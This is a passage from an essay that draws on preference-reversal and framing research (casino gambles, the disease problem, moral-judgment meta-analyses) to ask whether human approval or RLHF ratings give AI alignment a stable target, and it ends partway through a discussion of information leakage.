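# Constructed preferences and framing effects: does human approval give AI a stable target?

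## What would it mean for human approval to have a fixed content?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers have to give a system an aim, and an aim that is easy to measure can displace what people wanted. A video service that maximises viewing time may keep people watching long after they would rather have stopped. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants from its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) warn against optimising for engagement in this way. They consider reliance on the model acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. An older proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano goes further and makes that kind of approval the entire aim. The agent in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* takes whichever action its human operator would rate highest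 "upon reflection". The attraction is that nobody has to write out human values in advance, because the agent is guided by the operator's considered judgment.

Aiming a system at a person's considered judgment only helps if that judgment has some content to aim at. Since the late 1960s, psychologists and economists who study decisions have found that people's answers often depend on how the question is asked. If considered approval also depends on this, a system that predicts what a person would approve of is predicting something that the question's designer partly determines.

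### Preference, elicitation and endorsement

A preference is a ranking of options. Someone who would take the morning train over the evening one prefers the morning train. In rational choice theory, the standard economic account of decisions, preferences are also complete (a person ranks one of any two options higher or is indifferent between them) and transitive (someone who ranks x above y and y above z also ranks x above z). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that most alignment research adopted this account, and with it the assumption that a person's preferences stay the same over time and across contexts.

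Researchers and companies can't observe a preference directly, so they need an elicitation, which is any procedure that gets a person to state or show a preference. They might ask the person to choose between two options, name a price, give a rating out of ten, or fill in a form with a preset option.

Reflective endorsement is the approval a person gives after thinking a matter over, which can differ from their first reaction. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as layered, with momentary wants at one level and longer-term commitments at another, including views about which of one's own motives should take priority. For example, someone scrolling at one in the morning wants the next video and may also wish they didn't. The endorsement target on a given question is whatever the person would reflectively endorse, treated as what an AI should aim for.

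Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, sets out two requirements that preferences must meet before anyone can represent them as a quantity to maximise. Description invariance requires that equivalent descriptions of the options give the same ordering. A shopper who prefers one yoghurt to another when its label reads "95% fat-free" should still prefer it when the label reads "5% fat". Procedure invariance requires that equivalent methods of elicitation give the same ordering. One can compare two parcels on a pan balance or weigh each separately, and if the instruments work, the same parcel comes out heavier. Likewise, someone who chooses one flat over another should be willing to pay a higher maximum rent for it. When choices and prices disagree, the result is called a preference reversal. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, traced this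 pattern mainly to failures of procedure invariance.

### The claim under test

Write r(q, e) for the answer a person gives to question q under elicitation e. Suppose q is whether an AI assistant should turn down meeting invitations for its user when her week is full. The company could ask her yes or no (e₁). It could put the feature on a settings page, where it stays on unless she turns it off (e₂), or show her ten invitations that the assistant would have declined and have her rate each decision (e₃). A stable target exists on q if, after reflection, r(q, e) settles on the same answer for every reasonable e:

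r(q, e₁) = r(q, e₂) = r(q, e₃) = …

The claim concerns one person at one time, with the facts unchanged. If she turns against the feature because she learns that it declined an invitation from her sister, she is responding to new information, and nothing is wrong with her preferences. Slow change doesn't count against the claim either. *Compass* (2026), a paper on aligning social media feeds with what users want, stresses that people's preferences evolve with their goals, but a target can move over months and still have a definite position on any given day. Two people may also have different stable targets, but combining them is a separate problem.

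The claim depends on what counts as "reasonable". The word should exclude threats, trick questions, wording that the person misreads, and a form given to someone at the end of a twelve-hour shift. But one has to draw that line before looking at the answers. If a defender of stable targets may discard every elicitation that yields a dissenting answer, the claim becomes true of everyone and useless to a designer. A critic can be unfair in the opposite way, by treating two elicitations as equivalent when they differ in something the person has reason to care about. For example, when a settings page has the feature already on, the user may infer that the company recommends it, which is relevant information.

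"Settles" must also mean reaching the same view however the question is asked, because a person can become firm in different views depending on how she is asked. Suppose the user thinks for a week after the yes-or-no question and arrives at a confident no, but would have arrived at a confident yes had she started from the ten examples. Her approval is still not a stable target, because the two answers disagree, however confident she would be in either.

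Even when ratings agree, they may not measure what the designer intended. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" can give perfectly consistent ratings while answering a different question from the one the designer had in mind.

### Three hypotheses

Under the fixed hypothesis, a person has a preference before anyone asks about it and reports it with error. Some of the error may be random, and some may be a consistent bias caused by the method of asking, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy.

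The partial hypothesis is that preferences are fixed on some questions and open within a range on others. The user is certain that the assistant should never cancel a doctor's appointment. She has no settled view about lunches with colleagues, though nothing would make her approve of declining them all.

On the construction hypothesis, a person has no preference until someone asks for it. She may then form one while answering, called a constructed preference. Or she may have no opinion and answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

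In 1990, Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated the issue with a story about three baseball umpires, who rule whether each pitch is a ball or a strike. Slovic opens his article with the same story. One umpire calls pitches as he sees them. Tversky and Thaler compare him to people who perceive their own values much as they might take their temperature, possibly with bias, which is the fixed hypothesis. Another calls pitches "as they are". He represents people who know their values directly, like the multiplication table, which is the fixed hypothesis with no error. The third objects that "they ain't nothing till I call them". He represents the construction hypothesis, which Tversky and Thaler judged the best fit for the research they had reviewed.

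None of the umpires holds the partial hypothesis. A fourth umpire might hold it if he called pitches down the middle as they are but said that pitches at the edge of the strike zone are nothing until he calls them. The closest thing in Slovic's article is a passage from the psychologist David Krantz, who suggests that people have many goals with no common scale between them, so their ordering of options may be only partial. Slovic also limits his own claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, where people have no "master list" to read from. His claim is compatible with people knowing quite well what they want on many everyday questions.

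(An open range is different from a tie. Somebody who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a hundred pounds to the salary. Somebody who has not worked out how to weigh interesting work against living near family will probably still be undecided after the hundred pounds.)

The hypotheses differ in what an experimenter should expect to see:

| Hypothesis | Same method, asked again | Different methods, quick answers | Different methods, after reflection |
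|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Answers scatter around one value | Answers may differ by a steady bias | Answers converge, whichever came first |
| Partial | Steady on some questions, loose on others | Answers differ on the open questions, within limits | Answers converge on some questions; a range remains on others |
| Construction | Steady if the cues stay the same; close to random for a non-attitude | Answers follow whatever the method makes salient | Answers stay apart, or depend on where reflection began |

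The last column is the most useful for telling the cases apart, because the others are easy to misread. The difference between noise and pattern is one example. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a paper on whether people and AI judges notice when an experimenter swaps their stated choice for another, argues that averaging over many answers can deal with random noise but does not remove the structured errors that come from framing and context. A structured pattern is therefore good evidence against fixed preferences with purely random error, but it is not yet evidence against fixed preferences with biased reports. A scale that reads two kilos heavy also errs in a structured way, but the person on it still has a definite weight.

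Convergence can also mislead. Slovic reports that economists eventually eliminated preference reversals in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have found out what they had wanted all along, or they may have learned that inconsistency costs money and adopted some consistent rule, in which case the market produced the preference. To tell these apart, an experimenter would need to see whether people who start from different answers end at the same one. It can also help to check for other signs of a genuine preference, which Ghafouri and colleagues expect to persist over time, predict what the person does and fit with related attitudes. A rule that someone adopted to avoid penalties might well fail to predict their behavior once the penalties stop.

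### Quick choices and reflective approval

Most of the experiments in this literature record quick choices, made after reading a few lines. The endorsement target is what the person would approve of after thinking it over, so a defender of stable targets can accept all of these results and reply that they measure first reactions. The distinction is real, and *Compass* makes a similar one between preferences that users can state on demand and reflective preferences, which emerge as people keep considering their goals and how they want their feeds to shape their time and attention.

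But reflection still depends on elicitation. Someone has to prompt it, choose which considerations come up and in what order, decide when it ends, and choose how to record the result. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which presents a system that leads users through reflective dialogues with a language model, gives some support to both sides. It cites consumer research in which people stated more stable preferences after being prompted to weigh trade-offs, as one would expect if they already had definite preferences to find. It also describes reflection as turning latent values into concrete preferences, which sounds more like making preferences than finding them. And even if someone's answer is stable after one dialogue, a different dialogue might have led to a different and equally stable answer.

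Christiano concedes on Arbital that "upon reflection" still lacks a definition, and that training would in practice have to use a limited form of it, such as week-long interactions between people and existing AI systems. He answers the worry that the necessary reflection would never end by arguing that people might have to become radically wiser to judge a whole future, but need to know only what the AI knows to judge a single action. His example is an AI that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The operator only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think. This is a good argument that approval requires less reflection than one might fear, but it relies on the diamond being in one of the boxes whatever anyone thinks. It is disputed whether questions of value have answers that are independent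 of people's opinions in this way.

People's quick answers matter in their own right because AI companies train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a language model and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and scores new responses. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

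Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, explains that developers collect comparisons because people can usually recognise the better of two answers long before they could write it, and because many tasks, such as judging which of two poems is better, have no correct answer to check against. The resulting score is a stand-in for what people want, and the form of the question affects it. The people who rated answers for early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so a rater with no preference still had to favour one answer, whereas some other interfaces allow a tie. Ghafouri and colleagues note that time pressure also encourages snap judgments. They accept that human feedback may become less central as developers turn to rewards that a program can verify, but hold that it remains central in safety training.

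In the notation above, RLHF usually samples r(q, e) for a single elicitation e, before people have reflected much. Experiments on quick choices are therefore directly relevant to RLHF. They are relevant to reflective endorsement only if the differences between elicitations persist after people reconsider.

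## Can two ways of asking reverse what a person prefers?

Many of the early tests of procedure invariance used gambles, because a few numbers describe a gamble completely and nobody has to guess at hidden qualities. In one experiment that Slovic recounts, he and Sarah Lichtenstein took pairs of gambles to the floor of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. They published the results in 1973. A typical pair looked like this, in chips worth 25 cents each:

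- The P bet (P for probability) gives an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24.
- The $ bet gives a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5.

The expected value of a bet is what it would pay on average over many plays. Here it is the same for both:

P bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips

$ bet: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 158/12 − 50/12 = 9 chips

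A cautious person can therefore reasonably prefer the P bet, and a more adventurous person the $ bet. Both preferences are consistent with rational choice theory, provided that anyone who prefers the P bet also prices it higher than the $ bet.

Each participant chose one bet from the pair and later named the lowest price at which she would sell each of them. The choices split about evenly, but about 88% of participants asked a higher price for the $ bet, including 87% of those who had chosen the P bet. So a participant's choice barely predicted which bet she priced higher, and more than four in ten participants chose one bet but asked a higher price for the other.

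An obvious suspicion is that people saw little difference between the bets and chose carelessly. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had already checked this with students, who rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). The average was 2.94, and it was just as high when the student went on to reverse. The paper covers three experiments, and its results allow a comparison of how often people reversed in each direction:

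| Participants | Price they named | Stakes | Of P choices, share with $ priced higher | Of $ choices, share with P priced higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 14 | Lowest selling price | Real | 56% | 11% |

The lopsidedness is important because we would expect carelessness alone to produce mistakes in both directions. The effect was also stronger with selling prices. Students who imagined selling priced the $ bets on average $3.56 above their expected value, whereas students who imagined buying priced theirs slightly below it. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different bets. Expected utility theory allows some reversals with buying prices, because a buyer plays the bet after paying for it, but it allows none with selling prices.

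### The money pump

Someone who holds to both of her answers can lose money without ever playing a bet. Suppose she prefers the P bet but says that the $ bet is worth 20 chips to her and the P bet only 10. (These prices are invented for illustration.) An experimenter who owns both bets can then do the following, as Lichtenstein and Slovic explained to some of their participants:

1. He sells her the $ bet for 20 chips, which is what she said it was worth.
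2. He offers her the P bet in exchange for the $ bet. She accepts, because she prefers the P bet.
3. He buys the P bet from her for 10 chips, again at her own valuation.

He now has both bets back and 10 of her chips, and he can start again. She loses the difference between her two prices on every round.

This argument is about what her answers commit her to, and she may well refuse the trades. The first step is the weak point because she has to buy at the price she named as a seller, and people generally ask more for a bet than they would pay for it. Still, Slovic mentions a later experiment by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) in which a trading procedure did turn participants with inconsistent answers into money pumps.

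The students who played for real stakes had an unusually good chance to avoid contradicting themselves. They made every choice and set every price three times, and were reminded of their earlier answers before giving the final, binding ones. Eleven of the 14 reversed anyway, and the experimenter then interviewed them and tried to talk them out of it. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after he had explained the money pump. Two refused to change anything, insisting that their original answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

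The nine who gave way tell us little about true preferences, because the interviewer became more and more directive with anyone who resisted. The students' explanations are more informative. One said he had looked at the odds when choosing but at the points when pricing, which gave him "two different perspectives on the problem". Another said his assessment of the $ bet had changed once he no longer had another bet to compare it with. Neither describes making a mistake in reporting a preference he already had.

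### The economists' attempt to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that this result threatened their field's theory of choice. In 1979 they published experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic, they listed thirteen criticisms and possible artefacts, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They therefore had economists run the sessions. They also offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for task order and changes in participants' wealth, and tested whether people were treating the price question as a negotiation.

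To Grether and Plott's surprise, the reversals persisted. They concluded that real incentives made the effect stronger, although later theoretical work has questioned the measure of reversals behind that conclusion. Reilly (1982) raised the stakes further by putting the money on a desk in front of each participant and increasing the possible losses. This lowered the rate somewhat, but many reversals remained. Only market experiments that penalised inconsistency eventually eliminated them.

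The two questions would not be equivalent if participants treated naming a price as a negotiation. Someone asked for her lowest selling price may give an opening offer, as she would for a used car. To prevent this, the experimenters who used real stakes in 1971 drew a counteroffer at random after the participant had named her price. If the counteroffer was at least as high as her price, she sold the bet and received the counteroffer. Otherwise she played the bet. Her price determined whether she sold but not how much she received for the bet, so exaggerating could only make her miss sales she would have welcomed. For example, someone who would be happy with 12 chips but asks for 20 has to play the bet when the counteroffer is 15.

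Participants might still not have understood this. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) describes a simpler safeguard that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman used in their 1990 study, in which no bets were sold. If the pricing task counted for payment, the participant played whichever bet she had priced higher, so in both tasks she was in effect choosing which bet to play. She had nothing to gain by asking for more than a bet was worth to her, yet people's preferences still reversed between the two tasks.

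### Do preferences run in a circle, or do prices and choices disagree?

A reversal can come about in two ways. Write C(P) and C($) for the prices that a person puts on the bets. She chooses P over $, but C($) is greater than C(P). If each price really is the amount that she finds exactly as good as the bet, her preferences run in a circle:

C(P) is as good as P, P is better than $, $ is as good as C($), and C($) is more than C(P).

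Either her preferences are circular, which violates transitivity, or at least one of the prices doesn't match how she would choose between the bet and the cash, which violates procedure invariance. Some economists favoured the first explanation and built theories of choice that drop transitivity. The difference matters to anyone looking for a stable target, because a person with circular preferences has no ranking to find, even under a single method. A person who violates procedure invariance might still have one orderly ranking when she chooses and a different one when she names prices.

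Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated these cases by adding a sum of cash, X, that lay between the person's two prices. They then had her choose between X and each of the bets. Take the woman from the money pump, with prices of 20 and 10 chips, and let X be 15 chips. By her own prices, she should take the $ bet over the 15 chips and the 15 chips over the P bet. What she does instead shows where the problem lies:

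| $ bet or X? | P bet or X? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| $ bet | X | Intransitive: she chooses P over $, $ over X and X over P |
| X | X | She overpriced the $ bet |
| $ bet | P bet | She underpriced the P bet |
| X | P bet | She overpriced the $ bet and underpriced the P bet |

Between 40% and 50% of responses were reversals, the usual rate. Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive, and the other 90% broke procedure invariance. Overpricing of the long shot (the $ bet) was by far the most common cause and accounted for nearly two thirds of the patterns. The typical person who reversed said she wouldn't sell the long shot for less than 20 chips, then took 15 chips when she had to choose between them and the bet.

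This also limits what the money pump can show, because it works only on someone who treats her stated prices as binding. A person who would rather have 15 chips than the $ bet presumably won't give up 20 chips for it when somebody presents the purchase as a choice, so the pump fails at the first step.

"Overpriced" means only that the price for the long shot was too high relative to the person's choices. Slovic explicitly warns against taking the word to mean that choices are the true preference. One could just as well treat the prices as correct and say that people choose the long shot too rarely. So the diagnosis doesn't establish that choices reveal what people want and that prices for long shots are biased upward, which would preserve the fixed hypothesis in its biased form. To decide between these readings, one has to know why the methods disagree.

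### What each method brings to the fore

The leading explanation for the overpricing is scale compatibility, the idea that a feature of an option gets more weight when it is in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both amounts of money, so the prize gets more weight when someone prices a bet. Someone pricing the $ bet can start from its 79 chips and lower the figure to allow for the poor odds. The odds are hard to translate into chips, so she doesn't lower it enough. The P bet needs only a small correction, because its odds are good and its prize is modest. When she chooses between the bets, she has no sum of money to start from and can compare them feature by feature.

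The 1971 experiment with buying prices provides some evidence that people rely on different parts of the same information when they choose between bets and when they price them. Across its 49 pairs, the more the $ bet stood to lose compared with the P bet, the more often students chose the P bet (a correlation of .82), but this did not affect how they priced one bet relative to the other. Students tended to price the $ bet higher when its prize was larger relative to the P bet's (.55), but the relative size of the prizes was unrelated to their choices (−.03).

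A more direct test is to change the prizes. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky gave participants three pairs of bets with money prizes and three with prizes such as a dinner for two or a week's pass to all the cinemas in town. If scale compatibility causes reversals, there should be fewer with the second kind of prize, because it isn't in dollars as the price is. Reversals fell from 41% with money prizes to 24% with the others. This supports scale compatibility, but 24% is still a lot, and something else must be producing the remaining reversals.

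Preferences also reverse when no risk is involved. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman asked people to choose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, and 74% chose the earlier payment. When the same people said how much immediate cash they would accept in place of each payment, 75% put a higher price on the later one. More than half of them reversed their preference, again mainly because they overpriced the larger payment.

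Compatibility locates the distortion in the prices. The prominence effect locates it, at least partly, in the choices. In a problem devised by Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), about 600 people die on Israel's roads each year, and the government is considering two programmes:

| Programme | Expected casualties per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
| Y | 570 | $12 million |

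When people were asked to choose between the programmes, 67% favoured X, which saves more lives. Other groups saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive, a procedure called matching. For example, if the cost of X is missing and someone fills in $40 million, she finds the programmes equally good at that cost, so she should favour Y when X costs its actual $55 million. By this measure, only 4% favoured X.

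The extra $43 million for X prevents 70 more casualties, at about $614,000 each. Two thirds of the people who chose thought this was worth paying, and almost none of the people who matched did. These were different groups, so the result doesn't show that any particular person reversed their preference, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 63 points.

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic argue that when people choose, they rely on the most important attribute, here the number of lives, because this is easier than working out a trade-off and easier to justify. Matching requires people to give a number, which encourages arithmetic. Y spends $12 million to save 30 lives, so at the same rate X's 100 lives would cost $40 million. Anyone who fills in the blank this way will count as favouring Y, even if she hasn't thought about what a life is worth.

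Earlier work by Slovic found the same tendency within individuals. People adjusted two options, such as two typists who differed in speed and accuracy, until they judged them equal. In a later session they had to choose between the two. They tended to pick the one that was better on the more important dimension, although their choices should have been random if they valued the two equally.

So neither method is an obvious standard for correcting the other. Someone who chooses the life-saving programme because it is easy to defend may be taking a shortcut she would regret once she saw the costs worked out, or she may be making the choice she would stand by after long thought. The same difficulty arises with everyday goods. In a study by Irwin and colleagues, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% of them reversed in this way.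 If a system asks people to choose, it will infer that they care more about air quality, but if it asks what each improvement is worth to them, it will infer that they would rather have the computer.

### How much could random error explain?

On a rival account, people do have one preference and the reversals are noise. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the simplest version in 1971. Suppose that a person truly prefers the P bet with probability p, whatever the method, and reports the opposite of her true preference with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. The chance of seeing the usual reversal, in which she chooses P but prices $ higher, is then

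p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s).

The product on the left is the case where she prefers P and makes an error in pricing, and the one on the right is the case where she prefers $ and makes an error in choosing. Similar expressions cover the other three combinations of answers, and from the observed frequencies one can solve for p(1 − p). This quantity is at most .25, when p is one half, but the three experiments gave .295, .315 and .270, so no value of p fits any of them. Even with p set to one half, the nearest possible value, the model requires both directions of reversal to be equally common, whereas among the 173 students they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all answers.

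However, that refutes a rather crude model, which assumes that an error is equally likely whichever bet the person prefers. The top prize limits any sensible price for the P bet, while a price for the $ bet has a lot of room to be too high. The same tendency to make errors could therefore affect prices and choices quite differently, and a single, fixed preference might produce a lopsided pattern of reversals.

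Collins and James tested a more careful version of this idea with 60 participants, who each made 90 decisions for real stakes. They used a model by Blavatskyy in which a person has a stable attitude to risk but chooses with some randomness, and names a price as if making a noisy choice between the bet and every possible sum of cash. Besides giving the usual selling prices, participants received a sum of money and stated what chance of winning a given prize they would accept in its place. The model had to account for each person's choices, prices and probabilities together.

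| How people stated a value | Chose P but valued $ higher (observed / predicted) | Chose $ but valued P higher (observed / predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Cash price | 45% / 21% | 3% / 20% |
| Probability | 17% / 23% | 10% / 10% |

When people answer in cash prices, the error model accounts for less than half of the usual reversals. It also predicts about as many reversals in the opposite direction, where there were hardly any, so it explains almost none of the difference between the two. It does much better when people answer in probabilities, and in two further conditions of this kind its average predictions were within about four percentage points of the results. Collins and James conclude that the response method and random error together explain preference reversals. That seems fair, but their model doesn't include response methods, so they are attributing to the response method whatever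 random error doesn't explain. For cash prices that is most of the effect, though another model of error might leave less unexplained.

A fixed preference can look unstable for reasons other than noise. In *Preference Reversals During Risk Elicitation*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues had 240 people choose between sure amounts and a chance of winning or losing £400, and changed only the spacing of the sure amounts. With small chances of winning, people appeared mostly risk-seeking when the amounts ran £1, £2.70, £7.30, £20 and so on, but mostly risk-averse when the amounts were evenly spaced around the expected value. The researchers interpret this as evidence that people construct their preferences on the spot.

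Part of this reversal may come from how the valuations were measured. The researchers took a person's valuation to be the midpoint between the highest amount she rejected and the lowest she accepted. Someone who values a 1% chance of £400 at £3.50, a little under its expected value of £4, would reject £2.70 and accept £7.30 on the widely spaced list. The midpoint is £5, so she would count as risk-seeking. On the even list she would reject £2.80 and accept £4. The midpoint is £3.40, so she would count as risk-averse, even though her preference hadn't changed. The casino experiment doesn't have this problem, because its participants could name any price.

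Finally, a method that produces fewer reversals isn't necessarily better at finding out what people want. In the study by Collins and James, the probability questions agreed with people's choices more often than the cash prices did, but they also led to more clear mistakes, such as putting a higher value on the worse of two bets that offered the same prize at different odds. Collins and James also estimated each participant's attitude to risk, and how randomly they answered, separately for each method. People who were erratic under one method tended to be erratic under the others, but their attitudes to risk did not correlate across methods. The fixed hypothesis can explain answers about gambles only if attitudes to risk are stable, so this result counts against it, although with 60 participants and noisy estimates the study could have missed a modest correlation.

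## Does rewording a choice change the answer, and is that an error?

Preference reversals come from changing how people answer. Framing experiments keep the way of answering fixed and redescribe the same options, so they test description invariance. A framing effect is a change in judgment that comes from the new description.

The best-known example is the disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave to university students in class. The students imagined that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease, which experts expected to kill 600 people, and said which of two programmes they favoured. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths:

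| Version | Certain programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | A: 200 people will be saved. **72%** | B: 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 that nobody will. **28%** |
| Deaths (155 students) | C: 400 people will die. **22%** | D: 1/3 probability that nobody will die, 2/3 that 600 people will. **78%** |

If 200 of the 600 survive, 400 die, so A and C are the same programme, as are B and D. Yet 72% of respondents chose the certain programme when it was described in terms of lives saved, and only 22% did when it was described in terms of deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

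Each student saw only one version, so nobody gave contradictory answers. But if we assume that each student would also have answered the other version, the shares imply that at least half of them, sampling error aside, lacked a frame-robust judgment, one that stays the same across all the wordings tested. If all the switchers would have gone from A to D, they made up 50% of the class. Any who would have gone from B to C would cancel out some of those switchers in the totals, so even more students would have had to switch from A to D to produce the same gap.

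### Why the wording matters in prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch with prospect theory, which they had proposed in 1979. In this theory, people value outcomes as gains or losses from a neutral reference point. The value of a gamble with outcomes x and y, which have probabilities p and q, is

π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y).

Here v(x) is the subjective value of an outcome, and π(p) is the weight a person gives to its probability. People are less sensitive to changes farther from the reference point, so the difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels larger than the difference between gaining $110 and gaining $120. The same holds for losses.

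The wording of the disease problem moves the reference point. "200 people will be saved" invites a comparison with everybody dying, which makes the survivors a gain. "400 people will die" invites a comparison with nobody dying, which makes the deaths a loss. To see what follows, let the value of a number of lives be its square root, a curve chosen only for easy arithmetic, and take the probabilities at face value:

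| Version | Certain programme | Gamble | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | √200 = 14.1 | 1/3 × √600 = 8.2 | Certain programme |
| Deaths | −√400 = −20.0 | −2/3 × √600 = −16.3 | Gamble |

Saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the sure gain is attractive. But 400 deaths feel more than two thirds as bad as 600, so the gamble looks better than the sure loss. People also underweight moderate and high probabilities relative to certainty, which strengthens both preferences. Prospect theory also holds that people feel losses more strongly than equal gains, but this doesn't cause the switch, because doubling both values in the bottom row would still leave the gamble ahead.

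Under prospect theory, a person's sensitivities to gains and losses could be perfectly stable, and a researcher could measure them, but she would still have no single ranking of the programmes until something set the reference point. The theory describes how people react to a reference point, not which one they ought to use.

The disease problem is a case of risky-choice framing, in which people choose between a certain option and a gamble. In attribute framing, they judge one thing by one feature, without a gamble. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new medical treatment, which people rate more highly when told that 85% of patients survive for five years than when told that 15% die within that time. In a study by Duchon and colleagues, participants gave a research team a larger budget after reading that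 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than after reading that 20 had failed. The difference between the two kinds of framing matters to whether framing effects are errors, because the best defence of attribute framing doesn't easily apply to the disease problem.

### How large is the effect?

Most researchers report framing effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in units of the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The 50-point gap in the original disease problem is equivalent to a d of more than 1.

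Later studies found a smaller but still substantial effect. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) had teams in several countries run the same set of experiments on 36 samples, with 6,344 participants in total. Each team named its own country in the disease problem and called the disease simply "unusual". The effect was about 0.60, roughly equivalent to support for the certain programme rising from 36% to 64%. The project reported every sample's result, so selective publication can't have inflated this figure. Im and Chen (2022) found an effect of almost the same size, 0.61 on a closely related scale, among more than 100,000 people in 49 countries.

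These projects mostly repeated one problem. DeKay and colleagues (2022) varied it systematically, using human lives, money, animals or crops, stakes of different sizes and 13 different probabilities. The effect persisted across almost all of these changes and averaged about 26 percentage points. In a meta-analysis of published experiments on risky-choice framing, Steiger and Kühberger (2018) estimated an effect size of 0.52 after correcting for publication bias.

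The effect seems to shrink when the same person sees both versions. In an unpublished experiment that McKenzie and colleagues describe, 71% favoured the certain programme when they read about lives saved and 55% when they read about deaths. About a fifth of the participants gave different answers to the two versions. These numbers cover only the 53% of participants who passed a difficult comprehension question, so they may understate the effect among less attentive people. The participants also answered one version straight after the other, so somebody who recognised the problem could repeat her first answer, and that answer may have depended on which version came first. So we can't conclude that the other four fifths had a settled view before the experiment.

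### Moral judgments

People who judge an AI system's conduct often have to say whether it acted rightly, not just which option they prefer. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants on scenarios described in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. The average effect was 0.50 when different people saw the two versions and 0.67 when the same people saw both. The higher figure doesn't mean that framing has more influence when people see both versions, because the 0.67 divides the difference between versions by the spread in how much individuals' answers changed, while the 0.50 divides it by the spread in the answers themselves.

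The published studies probably exaggerate the effect. Few of the small ones found weak effects, and suspiciously many results fell just inside the usual threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues used a standard correction that adds hypothetical missing studies until small studies scatter evenly around the average. The correction added 93 results and cut the estimated effect from 0.50 to 0.22.

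It is unclear which estimate is more accurate. About 85% of the effect sizes come from the disease problem or a modified version of it, and large replications of that problem found an effect of about 0.6. The correction may therefore overshoot, since it treats any lopsided scatter as a sign of missing studies, when small studies may differ from large ones in other ways. But the replications don't establish the size of the effect for moral judgments in general, because participants in the disease problem say which programme they favour, not whether someone acted wrongly. Relatively few of the effect sizes come from other moral scenarios, such as versions of the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people by an action that kills someone else. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) found that more participants agreed to act when the choice was worded in terms of saving than in terms of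 killing.

As with the disease problem, the gap between groups gives only the smallest possible share of people whose answers would change with the frame, because switches in opposite directions cancel out. An earlier review by Demaree-Cotton (2016) subtracted such gaps from 100% and concluded that around 80% of the moral intuitions in these studies did not change with the frame. McDonald and colleagues object that this hides differences between people.

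McDonald and colleagues draw a conclusion about moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from other beliefs. These judgments are justified only if the process that produces them is reliable. If equivalent descriptions lead to incompatible judgments, at least one is wrong, so the process is unreliable to that extent. How much unreliability is too much depends on the stakes, and they accept that psychology can't settle this. The same applies to anyone collecting approval of an AI's conduct. A wording effect that hardly matters for the tone of an email might be intolerable in a rule about when the AI may deceive someone.

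Klein and colleagues also repeated an older experiment that is closer to rules of this kind. In 1941, Rugg asked Americans about speeches against democracy. When he asked whether the country should allow them, 62% said no, but when he asked whether it should forbid them, only 46% said yes. Klein and colleagues found a larger effect in the same direction. A developer who asks whether an assistant should be "allowed" to do something might similarly end up with a stricter rule than one who asks whether to "forbid" it. The two questions may not be quite equivalent, though, because forbidding sounds more forceful than not allowing, and someone might have reason to care about that difference.

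### Does the wording carry information?

The argument that one judgment must be wrong assumes that the descriptions are equivalent. Sher and McKenzie (2006) point out that two statements can be logically equivalent, in that each is true whenever the other is, and still convey different information to a listener. They argue that rationality requires the same judgment only when the statements also convey the same information. People don't choose their words at random, so a listener can learn something from which description a speaker chooses. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage.

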